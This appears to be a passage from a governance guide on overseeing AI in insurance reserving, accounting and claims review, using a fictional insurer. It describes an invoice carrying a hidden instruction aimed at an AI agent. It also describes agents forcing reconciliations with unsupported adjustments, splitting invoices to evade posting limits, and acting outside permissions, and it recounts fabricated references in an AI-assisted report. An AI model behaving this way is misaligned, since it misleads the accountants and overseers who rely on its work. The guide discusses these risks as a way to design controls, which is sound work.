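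Staff at all four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed could usually explain their adjustments, but they often gave causes for movements that were random. In a related survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reason for each adjustment, but none of the four observed companies did so effectively.

### What actuarial standards expect

An actuary who signs off a price or a reserve may rely on a model that a vendor or a colleague built. In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* (ASOP 56) applies when the model's output has a material effect on those who rely on it. Under the standard, an actuary who has limited ability to get information about the model or understand how it works should disclose the extent of the reliance. The actuary should also make a reasonable attempt to learn what the developer designed the model for, how it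 broadly operates, what its results are most sensitive to, and what its strengths and weaknesses are.

Under ASOP 56, an actuary who reuses a model should, where practical, check whether inputs carried over from last time are still appropriate. Larkfield's growth factor of 2.5 in the chain-ladder example is such an input. ASOP 56 also warns that several assumptions can each look reasonable but together produce an unreasonable result if all are slightly optimistic.

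The UK rules on understanding models are stricter than the American ones. The FRC's *TAS 100* (2023) requires actuaries to understand the models they use, including their limitations. Under the FRC's guidance, if an AI model is too complex to understand by reading the code, actuaries can use indirect methods, such as changing one input and watching the result. If they still cannot understand the model, they may be unable to comply and should reconsider using it. An American actuary in that position could disclose the problem and might be able to keep using the model. Disclosure is useful to a reader who can act on it, but it would not help Larkfield's board much to learn that nobody understands the model used to estimate its largest liability.

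TAS 100 also covers the adjustment itself. It requires actuaries to justify material judgments, consider credible alternatives and, when a decision will last, say what would require a review of the judgment behind it. They should also consider whether anyone has adjusted an assumption to reach a desired outcome. The FRC's *TAS 200* (2024), which has applied to insurance work since January 2025, adds that actuaries should compare events since the last reserve valuation with what they assumed, and explain any material difference. If Larkfield were British, it would therefore have to explain the extra $3 million of payments whether or not it adjusted the reserve.

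In an example from the FRC's guidance on models, an insurer replaces its chain-ladder method with a neural network, a type of machine-learning model. The actuary trains the committee that has to approve the model and has a reserving expert and a machine-learning expert review the work. When the actuary later lets the model update itself, the insurer sets a range of acceptable results and decides in advance what would stop the updates. It also keeps records so that it can restore an earlier version.

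Newer publications on AI mostly build on these standards. The FRC (2025) has added pricing examples to its guidance on proportionality, showing how actuaries can keep documentation short when time is tight. In the American Academy of Actuaries' *Professionalism in the Age of AI*, one adviser says he consistently refers actuaries to ASOP 56. The academy's discussion paper *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI* is not binding. The Australian Actuaries Institute (2026) published a practical guide with a university partner in September, saying risk management in financial services had not kept up with AI.

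The draft questions for US state examiners ask insurers to count separately the AI models with a material financial impact, including those used for rates and reserves. An insurer could easily leave its claims tool out of that count. According to the NAIC minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators that a claims tool can start as an operational matter but later affect the insurer's finances if its errors reach payments or reserve information. Larkfield's tool changes the reserve even when it makes no errors, so whoever runs it should tell the actuaries before launch.

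### A procedure for adjustments

Larkfield could require five things for every adjustment to a model's price or reserve:

1. **A written reason.** It names the fact that the model lacks and the evidence for it, such as "the disposal rate rose from 50% to 57.5% after the tool's launch, and average payments for each type of claim did not change".
2. **The size.** The record shows the estimate before and after, here $57.5 million and $50 million, and how the actuary calculated the difference.
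3. **An expiry date.** By then, someone has to make a fresh decision using new evidence.
4. **A second signature.** It comes from a qualified person whose bonus does not depend on the result.
5. **A later comparison.** Larkfield keeps both estimates and checks which was closer to the final cost.

The expiry date should fall when useful evidence will be available, which can be long before the last claim closes. If claims have become more expensive and the old payment pattern still holds, total payments will grow from $23 million to $36.8 million in the second year, an increase of $13.8 million. If the tool only brought forward payments that Larkfield would have made in that second year, the total will reach the usual $32 million, an increase of $9 million. Assuming even payments through the year, Larkfield would have paid about $6.9 million after six months in the first case and $4.5 million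 in the second. It could set the expiry date at 30 June and agree now to reopen the question if payments in those six months exceed $5.7 million, the midpoint. It would also need to recheck the disposal rate, because the tool might still be speeding up payments.

The adjustment should not lapse automatically on its expiry date, because a missed meeting would then make the reserve jump by $7.5 million. For a price, the expiry date has to allow time to prepare a new filing.

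As with an escalated claim, the second person should see the evidence (here the triangle and the closed-claim counts) before hearing which figure the first person prefers. When several adjustments need approval, reviewers should consider the largest first. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to change the early forecasts and leave the later ones unchanged as they tire.

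Larkfield could also set a minimum size for adjustments, perhaps 1% of the reserve, to discourage changes that take time and rarely help. On a reserve of $27 million, that is $270,000. Larkfield should still correct plain errors below that size. It should also keep a running total of any small adjustments it allows, because four cuts of $250,000 would add $1 million to profit even though each was below the minimum.

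Comparing the estimates with the final cost is simple for one adjustment. If the 2026 accidents finally cost $51 million, the adjusted estimate was wrong by $1 million and the original by $6.5 million, so the adjustment helped. Judging the people who make adjustments takes longer. If Larkfield makes one each quarter for three years and eight of the 12 improve the estimate, someone choosing at random between the two estimates would do at least that well about 19% of the time. The reasons for the adjustments and their direction may be more informative. If most of the other four were reductions made just before the year-end accounts, Larkfield has learned something useful even from 12 cases.

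If Larkfield keeps renewing the same adjustment, it should change the model. The FRC guidance suggests tracking the number and size of adjustments made outside a model, and considering a change to the model or limits on its use when the adjustments become significant. By the third renewal, faster payment is no longer new information, so the actuary should build it into the growth factor and the validator should test the new version.

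## Checking AI work in accounts and financial reports

An adjusted reserve enters a company's accounts through a journal entry, the record that accountants make in the ledger for every bill, payment and estimate. The debits and credits in each entry must add up to the same amount. AI can prepare these entries from invoices and contracts, but an entry that balances can still be wrong.

### One invoice, from arrival to report

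Suppose a software company bills Larkfield $120,000 on 1 December 2026 for a year's use of a claims program, starting that day. Larkfield's AI agent reads the invoice and prepares an entry, which should record $10,000 as a cost for December and $110,000 as a prepayment, an asset that becomes a cost at $10,000 a month. The credit side should show the $120,000 Larkfield owes. If the agent treats the whole bill as a December cost, the total still matches the invoice, but profit before tax is $110,000 too low in 2026 and $110,000 too high in 2027.

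| Step | Control | Owner | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice arrives | Match it with the order, the contract and the supplier's verified bank account | Purchasing clerk | Invoice, order and contract |
| Agent prepares the entry | Fixed rules check that it balances and that the invoice is not already in the ledger | Finance systems manager | Model and prompt version, documents used, results of the checks |
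| Approval | Read the contract and decide the account and the month | Accountant | The accountant's own calculation, with name and time |
| Posting | The ledger software accepts only approved entries | Ledger administrator | Log linking the approval to the entry |
| Month-end | Compare the list of prepayments with the ledger, and costs with the previous month's | A second accountant | Signed reconciliation that explains each difference |
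| Report | Trace large figures back to their entries and check the notes | Finance director | A trail from the published figure to the invoice |

Larkfield needs less other evidence if the accountant does a separate calculation. COSO, a US body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) says that managers rely on AI if they approve an entry using only the AI's output, but not if someone repeats the work, on all the entries or a sample, and documents the result. A company that relies on AI has to record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples and dealt with exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control works. A quick approval therefore saves less work than it seems to, because Larkfield then has to prove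 that the agent is reliable.

Approving every entry the agent prepares won't catch an entry it fails to prepare. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI estimated unbilled costs from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the AI stopped recording the monthly cost. The team found the omission only when it compared the month's costs with what it expected. If this happened at Larkfield with a service that cost $30,000 a month, profit would look $30,000 too high in each month without a bill.

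### Why one agent should not prepare and approve

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a transaction alone. A clerk who could add a supplier, enter its invoice, approve it and pay it could send money to an invented company. An AI agent with all four permissions creates the same opportunity for anyone who can influence it, including a supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice.

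A second copy of the same model is a poor choice for approving entries because it will probably misread the same documents in the same way. Suppose the first copy gets 40 entries wrong. If the second makes the same mistake on 30 of them and catches eight of the other ten, 32 errors remain. An accountant who caught only 12 of the 40 would leave 28.

Checking one model's work with a different company's model may help less than hoped. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on month-end work and found that the best three failed in very similar ways. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave a new lease's floor area as the total for the whole company. On another task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 took a wrong figure from the same source. COSO's suggested checks include comparing independent models. A disagreement between two models is a good reason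 to look at an entry, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the entry is right.

The people who configure an AI agent should not also have the authority to approve its output, as COSO advises. In COSO's example, an agent automatically posts a match between two records only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold, and staff check a sample of the results. Larkfield should also give each agent its own login, so that the log shows which one prepared an entry and which one changed it.

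### What to leave to software and what to an accountant

| Software should check | An accountant should decide |
|---|---|
| Debits equal credits | Whether a payment is a cost or an asset |
| The ledger agrees with the bank statement | How large an estimate should be |
| Nobody has already paid the invoice | How to record an unusual deal |
| Every entry has a document attached | What the accounts need to disclose |

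Software with fixed rules may be better than AI at finding errors that a rule can detect. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) created a year of records for each of 30 fictional Brazilian companies. Each set contained one error that a rule could detect, such as a duplicated posting, and one that required judgment, such as personal spending recorded as a business cost. The rules caught 28 of the 30 errors of the first kind and none of the second. The better of two AI agents caught 58% of each kind. That agent could have run the same rules at any time, but both agents often used up their 60 allowed actions without reporting anything.

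Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory, partly because a file in the first test revealed the types of error. In a later test with 60 sets of records, adding an agent to a stronger set of rules produced nine more correct findings and 123 false ones. Having the model only transcribe scanned pages for the rules to check worked better. But the fixed rules missed all 15 delivery stamps that spelled out the month, while the agent caught every one. Larkfield should run the rules on every entry automatically, rather than let the agent decide when to use them, and test them whenever a supplier changes its documents.

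Auditors use simple rules to choose which entries to examine. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) includes rules that select the largest amounts, late entries, and entries made at weekends or outside working hours. In one of its tests, a reviewer can examine at most 100 of 102,429 entries. An agent that works through the night would set off the working-hours rule constantly, so Larkfield might instead look for changes to the agent's settings outside working hours.

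Accounts can also be wrong even when they reconcile. In a worked example from Benchek and colleagues, a model had to check whether a law firm had correctly recorded costs it had paid for its clients. The ledger and the supporting list both showed a balance of zero, so the model concluded that the ledger needed no correction. It missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees that the firm had recorded as a cost instead of an asset. The model had found the bills but had not opened the document that explained how to treat them.

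### How well AI does accounting work

In 2025 the research company Penrose had AI models close a real software company's books using a year of its financial data. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that after the first month the strongest models were typically within 1% of a human accountant's balances. Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models recorded some transactions before they understood the data, then struggled to correct them, and each month's mistakes carried over into the next. A company can limit this by having a person reconcile and lock each month before the AI starts the next.

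Most newer tests start the model afresh on each task. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on turning bundles of business documents into journal entries and a balance sheet.

| Test | Published | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose, in Public Accountant | 2025 | Close a real company's books month by month | Within 1% after one month, later more than 15% out |
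| Tumpati and colleagues | June 2026 | 710 bundles of invented documents | 46% of balance sheets exactly right |
| Benchek and colleagues | July 2026 | 160 month-end tasks at ten invented companies | 56.4% of marking criteria met; 2.6% of tasks fully right on all eight attempts |
| Theodoro and Theodoro | November 2026 | Find errors in 30 invented companies' records | 58% of errors found by an agent |

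The scores in *APEX-Accounting* are low partly because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks that three earlier models had found difficult. AI companies have also released stronger models since. Even so, there were 93 tasks out of 160 that no model fully solved on any attempt. The tasks did not let a model ask a colleague a question, as a real accountant would.

ERP News reported in April 2026 that AI models were over 90% accurate at classifying transactions and preparing journal entries, but far less accurate at the whole month-end close, in a test by DualEntry, which sells accounting software. Small error rates add up over a whole close, as they do over the many rules in an insurance claim. If each of 200 entries is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 13%.

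As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes are the kind that software cannot detect. *MBABench-2.0* (October 2026) tested AI agents on building financial spreadsheets. Among the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the failed attempts came from misreading the task or poor professional judgment, and 13% from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. One common mistake was to pay staff a full month's salary twice a month.

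*FinBalance* shows why software should do the adding up. One model, DeepSeek Chat, got 7% of its balance sheets exactly right, but when the researchers' software added up the entries it had written, 47% were right. The researchers also showed three models where their totals disagreed and let them revise their answers once. The share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at reporting that the documents contradicted each other. If Larkfield's agent cannot reconcile an entry after one attempt, a person should therefore look at the documents before the agent forces the totals to agree.

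AI can still be useful to accountants. In a field study by Choi and Xie, accountants who used AI software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers with 12% more detail, MIT Sloan reports. Those accountants still did part of the work themselves, whereas most of the tests measure how AI performs without accountants.

### The Deloitte report

In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 consulting report to the Australian government. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported that the firm admitted using AI, and that the report contained three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The corrected version removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes. Accountants also need to check that the sources and quotations in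 AI-assisted work are real.

A researcher outside the firm had spotted the errors, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025; the fee is in US dollars). Emails released by DEWR, the government department that commissioned the report, include a journalist's question about one of the cited books. The reference gave an author, a publisher, a year and page numbers, so it would have looked convincing to anyone who did not search for the book. Deloitte apologised in a letter on 14 October. The department corrected the report again in February 2026 (DEWR, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

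A reviewer who knew nothing about welfare policy could have looked for each book in a library catalogue and searched the judgment for the quotation. If a report had 100 references and each took five minutes to check, the work would take a little over eight hours. At A$300 an hour, that would cost A$2,500, or less than 1% of the fee.

In accounts, a reviewer also has to check that the document supports the entry. Tumpati and colleagues examined one model's entries and found that 52% of those with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions to cite carefully made almost no difference. For Larkfield's $120,000 entry, the reviewer has to find the dates of the service in the invoice or the contract, not just confirm that the invoice exists.

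### What auditors and regulators expect

COSO advises companies to treat AI output as a claim that needs evidence, and to match the amount of human checking to the risk. The newest guidance from regulators is mostly for the auditors who examine a company's accounts, but it gives Larkfield a good idea of what those auditors may ask for.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. It has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI, according to Fieldguide, an audit software company. Existing standards apply, including amendments on how auditors use technology to analyse large amounts of electronic data. The amendments apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies' 2026 accounts are the first affected.

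The PCAOB may go further. CalCPA reports that the board asked for public comments after a new chair took over in early 2026. Many respondents wanted AI near the top of its agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). George Botic, who led the board before then, had said AI could help auditors find irregularities but relying on it too much could weaken their scepticism (NYSSCPA, 2025).

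In March 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on generative and agentic AI, which its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls the first from any audit regulator. According to GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human*, the guidance identifies three risks: auditors may misuse an output, the output may be deficient, or the work may not meet auditing standards. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) groups the remedies into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. Firms use professional judgment to decide how much of each they need, so a firm could justify less human review if it had tested the system thoroughly.

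State examiners may ask US insurers similar questions. The NAIC draft asks which AI systems produce or affect material information in the financial statements, and how each high-risk model affects the company's controls.

### When to reject an entry

A claims handler should usually let the system's answer stand unless something specific in the file contradicts it. For journal entries, the presumption should be the opposite. The preparer has to support the entry, and sending it back usually costs only a short delay. Larkfield's reviewers should reject an entry if any of these applies:

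| Reason | Example | What Larkfield needs before posting |
|---|---|---|
| No traceable source | The agent cites a contract that nobody can find | The contract, or an entry based on documents that exist |
| Failure to reconcile | Prepayments in the ledger are $10,000 higher than the supporting list | An explanation of the difference, and a correction |
| Above the preparer's authority | An agent that may post up to $5,000 tries to post $120,000 | Approval from someone with a high enough limit |

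An agent may try to fix a failed reconciliation with a "miscellaneous adjustment" of $10,000. The reviewer should reject this entry because it has no source. The ledger software should apply the agent's limit to each invoice's total, so that the agent cannot avoid the limit by splitting a $120,000 invoice into 24 entries of $5,000. Reviewers should return a rejected entry with the reason instead of quietly correcting it. Otherwise the finance systems manager won't know that the agent made a mistake.

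The rule would not catch the agent's original mistake of treating the whole software bill as a December cost, because the invoice is real, the totals agree, and the accountant has the authority to approve the amount. Larkfield might let the agent post small, routine entries that pass all three tests, but an accountant still has to read the contract for an entry like this one.

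## Checking that the controls work after launch

The override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect about live review, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the reviews. Larkfield's system recommends 2,000 denials a month, of which 200 are wrong. Its reviewers change 120 of the wrong denials and 90 of the right ones, an override rate of 10.5%. Perfect reviewers would change only the 200 wrong denials, and their rate would be nearly the same, at 10%.

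| Reviewers | Wrong denials changed | Right denials changed | Override rate | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | $400,000 |
| Larkfield's | 120 | 90 | 10.5% | $255,000 |
| Careless | 60 | 150 | 10.5% | $405,000 |
| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 10% | $50,000 |

The cost includes $2,000 for each wrongful denial that remains, $500 for each wrongful payment and $25 for each review. The careless reviewers have the same override rate as Larkfield's, but the company would be better off with no reviews than with theirs.

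A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose it falls to 7.2%, with reviewers changing 144 denials. If the system has improved and only 80 denials are wrong, reviewers who are as careful as before might change 48 of those and 96 correct ones. If the system is no better and the reviewers are less careful, they might change 72 wrong denials and 72 correct ones. The rate is still worth watching, because a sudden change is a reason to investigate. A reviewer who confirms 300 denials in a row, when about 30 are expected to be wrong, is probably not reading them.

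### Known-answer cases

Larkfield can measure the catch rate directly by mixing test cases with known answers into reviewers' everyday work. The best test cases are old claims that the system got wrong, with the names and dates changed. If reviewers catch 36 of 60 known errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% range of about 48% to 72%. That whole range is well above the 24% at which reviewing denials starts to pay for itself, but it is wide enough that a fall to 30 of 60 in the next quarter could easily be due to chance.

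Larkfield should also count the catches by type of error. The 36 catches might be 18 out of 20 mistyped figures, 12 out of 20 figures from the wrong place and only six out of 20 misapplied rules. With 20 cases, the true catch rate for misapplied rules could be from about 15% to 52%, but even 52% would be low enough to justify more training.

Larkfield could spread the 60 errors over three months and add 60 correct denials, so that a reviewer who recognises a test case still has to work out whether the denial is correct. The 120 extra reviews would cost $3,000 and raise the share of wrong denials among the cases reviewers see from 10% to 10.8%, too little to make them more alert.

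The test cases must never reach a customer. The software should mark each one in a field that reviewers can't see, and block any letter or payment. It should also keep the cases out of the actuaries' data, since invented claims would distort the count of closed claims.

Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. If six reviewers share the 60 errors, each sees about ten. A reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors would, by chance, catch four or fewer of the ten about one time in six, so Larkfield should use individual scores to plan training and not to discipline anyone.

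The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar test. *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one optional way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

### Second decisions on real claims

Known-answer cases test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody has already found. To find other kinds, experienced handlers can decide a random sample of real claims again, without seeing what the system or the first reviewer decided.

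Reviewers override 210 of the 2,000 denials and let 1,790 stand. Suppose the experienced handlers recheck 200 of the denials that stand and find nine wrong, which suggests that about 81 of the 1,790 are wrong. They also recheck 70 of the overrides and agree with 40, which suggests that about 120 of the 210 were right. The estimated catch rate is 120 ÷ (120 + 81), or 60%. Rechecking these 270 decisions at 20 minutes each costs $5,400 a month.

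With only nine errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, so Larkfield should combine several months of results. If this estimate stays well below the one from known-answer cases, the test cases may be too easy, or reviewers may have learned to spot them.

No insurer or insurance regulator seems to have published how often human reviewers catch errors in AI decisions or override them. The closest public data come from American unemployment insurance. States draw weekly random samples of paid and denied claims for independent investigators to audit, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2023). Taking part is mandatory, and the audits aim to find system-wide problems, according to *Workers Denied* (2025) by the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights.

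NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) reports that the national rates of improper denial in 2020 were 17.7% for denials based on past earnings, 10.3% for those based on how the job ended and 13.1% for those on other grounds. In New Mexico, the rate in one category reached 45%. These figures cover decisions by public agencies, not reviews of AI, so Larkfield can't use them as a benchmark, but they show that sampling denials is practical on a large scale and can reveal many errors.

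The samples can also be fairly small. In an example report for a fictional state, the U.S. Department of Labor uses 128 of 24,304 cases to estimate an improper denial rate of 11.55%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The estimate is precise enough to show a serious problem but not a small improvement.

The unemployment investigators obtain missing information and establish facts for themselves, which someone rechecking only the file cannot do. If a customer's renewal letter never reached Larkfield's file, every handler who rechecked the claim would confirm the wrong denial. Larkfield could phone the customer in perhaps 30 of its 200 rechecked denials to find out how often this happens.

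### Payments, review times, complaints and groups

Larkfield's monthly check of 200 payments shows whether the system still pays the right claims, but the other 7,800 are still automated decisions. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* says that under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, every decision needs meaningful human involvement, and spot checks do not count. A British insurer would therefore still need the legal safeguards for significant automated decisions, however large its sample.

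The spread of review times is more useful than the average. If half of all reviews take one minute and half take 49, the average is 25 minutes, which hides the one-minute reviews. Larkfield should count the reviews that were too short for anyone to read the documents, and compare them with the log of which documents the reviewer opened. Long reviews are only weak evidence of accuracy, since slower people in the emissions experiment were hardly more accurate.

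Complaints, like appeals, don't give an error rate, but they can reveal a fault nobody thought to test for. Larkfield should record with each complaint the system version and the stated reason for the decision. Five complaints about the same reason in one week after an update are worth investigating, even if the monthly total is normal.

Larkfield also needs to compare groups after review, because reviewers can add unfairness. Suppose the system refuses 500 claims in each of two districts, and reviewers overturn 60 refusals in the first and 40 in the second. The system may have made more mistakes in the first district, or the reviewers may have missed more in the second. Rechecking a sample of the refusals that reviewers upheld in each district would help show which happened. NELP notes that the unemployment programme cannot compare people by race, gender or language without collecting more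 data.

### Retest triggers

These measures are useful only if someone acts on a bad result. Before launch, Larkfield should agree what will trigger a retest, whom the claims analyst must tell that day and what will change in the meantime.

| Trigger | Whom to tell first | Until the retest is finished |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the model, prompt, data, tools, permissions or computing budget | Validator | Keep using the old version |
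| More than five of the 100 old claims in the weekly rerun get a different answer | Validator, then the vendor | Handlers set the amounts |
| Estimates differ from repair bills by more than 2% over a month | Validator and actuaries | Handlers set the amounts |
| Six or more errors found in the 200 sampled payments | Duty claims manager | Cut the agent's payment limit from $500 to $200 |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 24 of 60 known errors | System owner | Handlers decide before they see the system's answer |
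| Staff use an output for a new purpose | System owner | Stop the new use |
| An agent acts outside its permissions | Duty claims manager | Stop the agent |

Each number is a compromise between false alarms and delay. The monthly sample of payments normally contains two or three errors, and six or more would occur by chance in about one month in 28. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the sample would reach six errors in only about 35% of months, and Larkfield would have a 72% chance of noticing within three months. A lower trigger would detect the problem sooner but cause more unnecessary retests. Larkfield should also retest once a year, even if no trigger has been reached.

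Connecticut may soon require insurers to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and to have a way to halt unauthorised AI actions, under a proposal reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026). The state already expects insurers, under a 2024 bulletin, to check their models regularly for drift and to retest them for errors and bias, according to JD Supra.

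### When to narrow the limits and when to stop

Larkfield can often narrow what a system does without switching it off. Suppose the system recommends about 100 denials each working day, and the share that are wrong rises from 10% to 25%. Reviewers catch 15 of the 25 wrong denials, and the other ten cost $20,000, or $2,000 each. Larkfield could instead pass those 100 claims to handlers without a recommendation. If that adds 20 minutes per claim, it costs $2,000 a day. Leaving wrongful payments aside, the change saves money if handlers would wrongly deny fewer than nine of the 100 claims.

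Fairly weak evidence should be enough for the duty manager to narrow the limits, because a few days of extra work do little harm if the alarm is false. Widening the limits again should require a retest and the system owner's approval.

Larkfield should stop the system completely if it acts outside its permissions or causes harm the company cannot reverse, or if nobody can tell which claims a fault has affected. A smaller restriction won't help in the last case, because nobody knows what to restrict. Larkfield should also stop the system if continuing would break the law, regardless of the cost comparison.

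The ICO suggests having a fallback ready and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the system. The fallback may be a hybrid in which software processes each case and a person then checks it. Larkfield has to make sure that the hybrid does not depend on the part that failed.

### Finding and repaying customers

Fixing a fault does not compensate the customers it has already harmed. Suppose a vendor's update on 3 March makes the system overlook recent renewals, and Larkfield discovers this six weeks later. By then, it has refused claims from 150 customers because their policies had supposedly ended. Rechecking all 150 takes 50 hours and costs $3,000. If 36 of the customers had renewed, Larkfield should pay their claims, with interest, without waiting for them to ask. If only one in ten complained, Larkfield would find only about four of them by waiting for complaints.

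The search depends on records that Larkfield has to keep from the start, especially the system version and the stated reason for each decision. Larkfield should also recheck a sample of other refusals from those six weeks, in case the update caused a second fault. It then has to correct any consequences of the refusals, such as a higher premium or a note in a fraud database, and tell the actuaries, because 36 more payments affect the reserve.

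A wrong labour rate needs a different remedy. Larkfield can recalculate every payment with software and send each customer the difference, about $60, even though almost none of them would have known to complain.

Sometimes a reviewer is at fault. The ICO expects organisations to have a way to re-review or overturn decisions if, for example, there is "one rogue human reviewer". If Larkfield finds from its access log that one of its six reviewers confirmed a month's share of denials, about 333, without opening any of the files, deciding them all again would cost about $6,700.

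Some mistakes may be found too late for the customer to reopen the claim. The U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet* has separate codes for underpayments that lead to a further payment and those that finality rules leave in place, but counts both as underpayments. Larkfield should likewise count every wrong decision in its error rate, including those it no longer has to correct, though it can still choose to pay the customer in those cases.

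### Practising without the system

Larkfield can stop a system safely only if its handlers have kept their skills. Wang and Baiocchi's trial design can detect a loss of skill, but they describe the evidence on whether it happens as nascent. Larkfield should therefore measure whether its handlers are losing skills instead of assuming that they are.

After a year, every handler at Larkfield may have used the system, so it needs a baseline from before launch. Before launch, 20 handlers could each decide 25 old claims without the system, then repeat the test every six months with a different set of similar difficulty. With 500 decisions in each test, a rise in the error rate from 8% to 13% would probably not be due to chance, but a rise to 10% easily could be.

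Larkfield should also hold a drill in which one team works for a day without the system. It can scale up the result to estimate how long the whole department would cope. Suppose 500 claims arrive each working day and handlers can settle 320 without the system. After a three-day outage, 540 claims are waiting. If the department can settle 560 a day once the system is back, clearing the backlog takes another nine working days.

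The drill should begin with the duty manager's deputy using the stop switch on a day when the manager is away. This can reveal faults that no written policy would show, such as a deputy who can't find the switch or lacks permission to use it. AM Best's slides for US regulators, published by the NAIC, list governance that survives staff turnover as a sign of strength.

### The evidence that AM Best and regulators want

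Edin Imsirovic said the answer he hears most is that "a human is in the loop", with little documentation behind it. This is an informed impression. According to the NAIC minutes, AM Best has no official process for gathering this information and some companies volunteer more than others, so some insurers may have good records that he has not seen.

Susan Halpin of the Connecticut Association of Health Plans said that health insurers' use of AI varies but that "all rely on the work of a Human-in-the-Loop" for critical decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *CT bill would prohibit AI use by health insurers*. Even if that is true, an examiner would also need to know how often those reviewers change a decision and how often those changes are right. In recruitment, the ICO found that many employers described their tools as "decision-support" although there was often no meaningful human involvement,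 according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

Imsirovic looks for a real case in which a person changed or stopped an outcome, and for monitoring that led to action, such as a changed threshold, a limit on the model's use or more human review. In its slides, AM Best asks whether review is substantive given the volume of work and the time available, and whether a breached threshold leads to a documented response.

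One example of a reviewer catching a wrong denial is weak evidence that review works. Reviewers who caught only 5% of Larkfield's wrong denials would still produce ten examples a month, and the company could show an examiner the best one. An examiner would learn more by choosing a week at random and asking for every override from that week, along with the latest catch rate and the number of test cases used to calculate it.

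A record showing that monitoring led to action is harder to fake, because it has to match the company's other records. Larkfield's record might show that the April sample contained eight wrong payments, that the duty manager cut the agent's limit to $200 the same afternoon, that the validator traced the errors to an update, and that Larkfield repaid the affected customers before restoring the limit in May. The examiner can check each step against the payment log.

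State regulators are moving in the same direction. According to PYMNTS, insurers will need to show how they govern AI, not just say that they do so responsibly. For systems that affect consumers directly, the NAIC draft includes questions on whether a human is in the loop, whether volumes are high, and how the insurer finds and resolves errors. It also covers how insurers track complaints that result from AI, and whether a high-risk model has led to regulatory action such as restitution.

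The draft has no question about catch rates or override rates. Adding one about catch rates would give insurers a reason to measure them. Their answers would be confidential, though, so the public would learn the results only if regulators published the totals.
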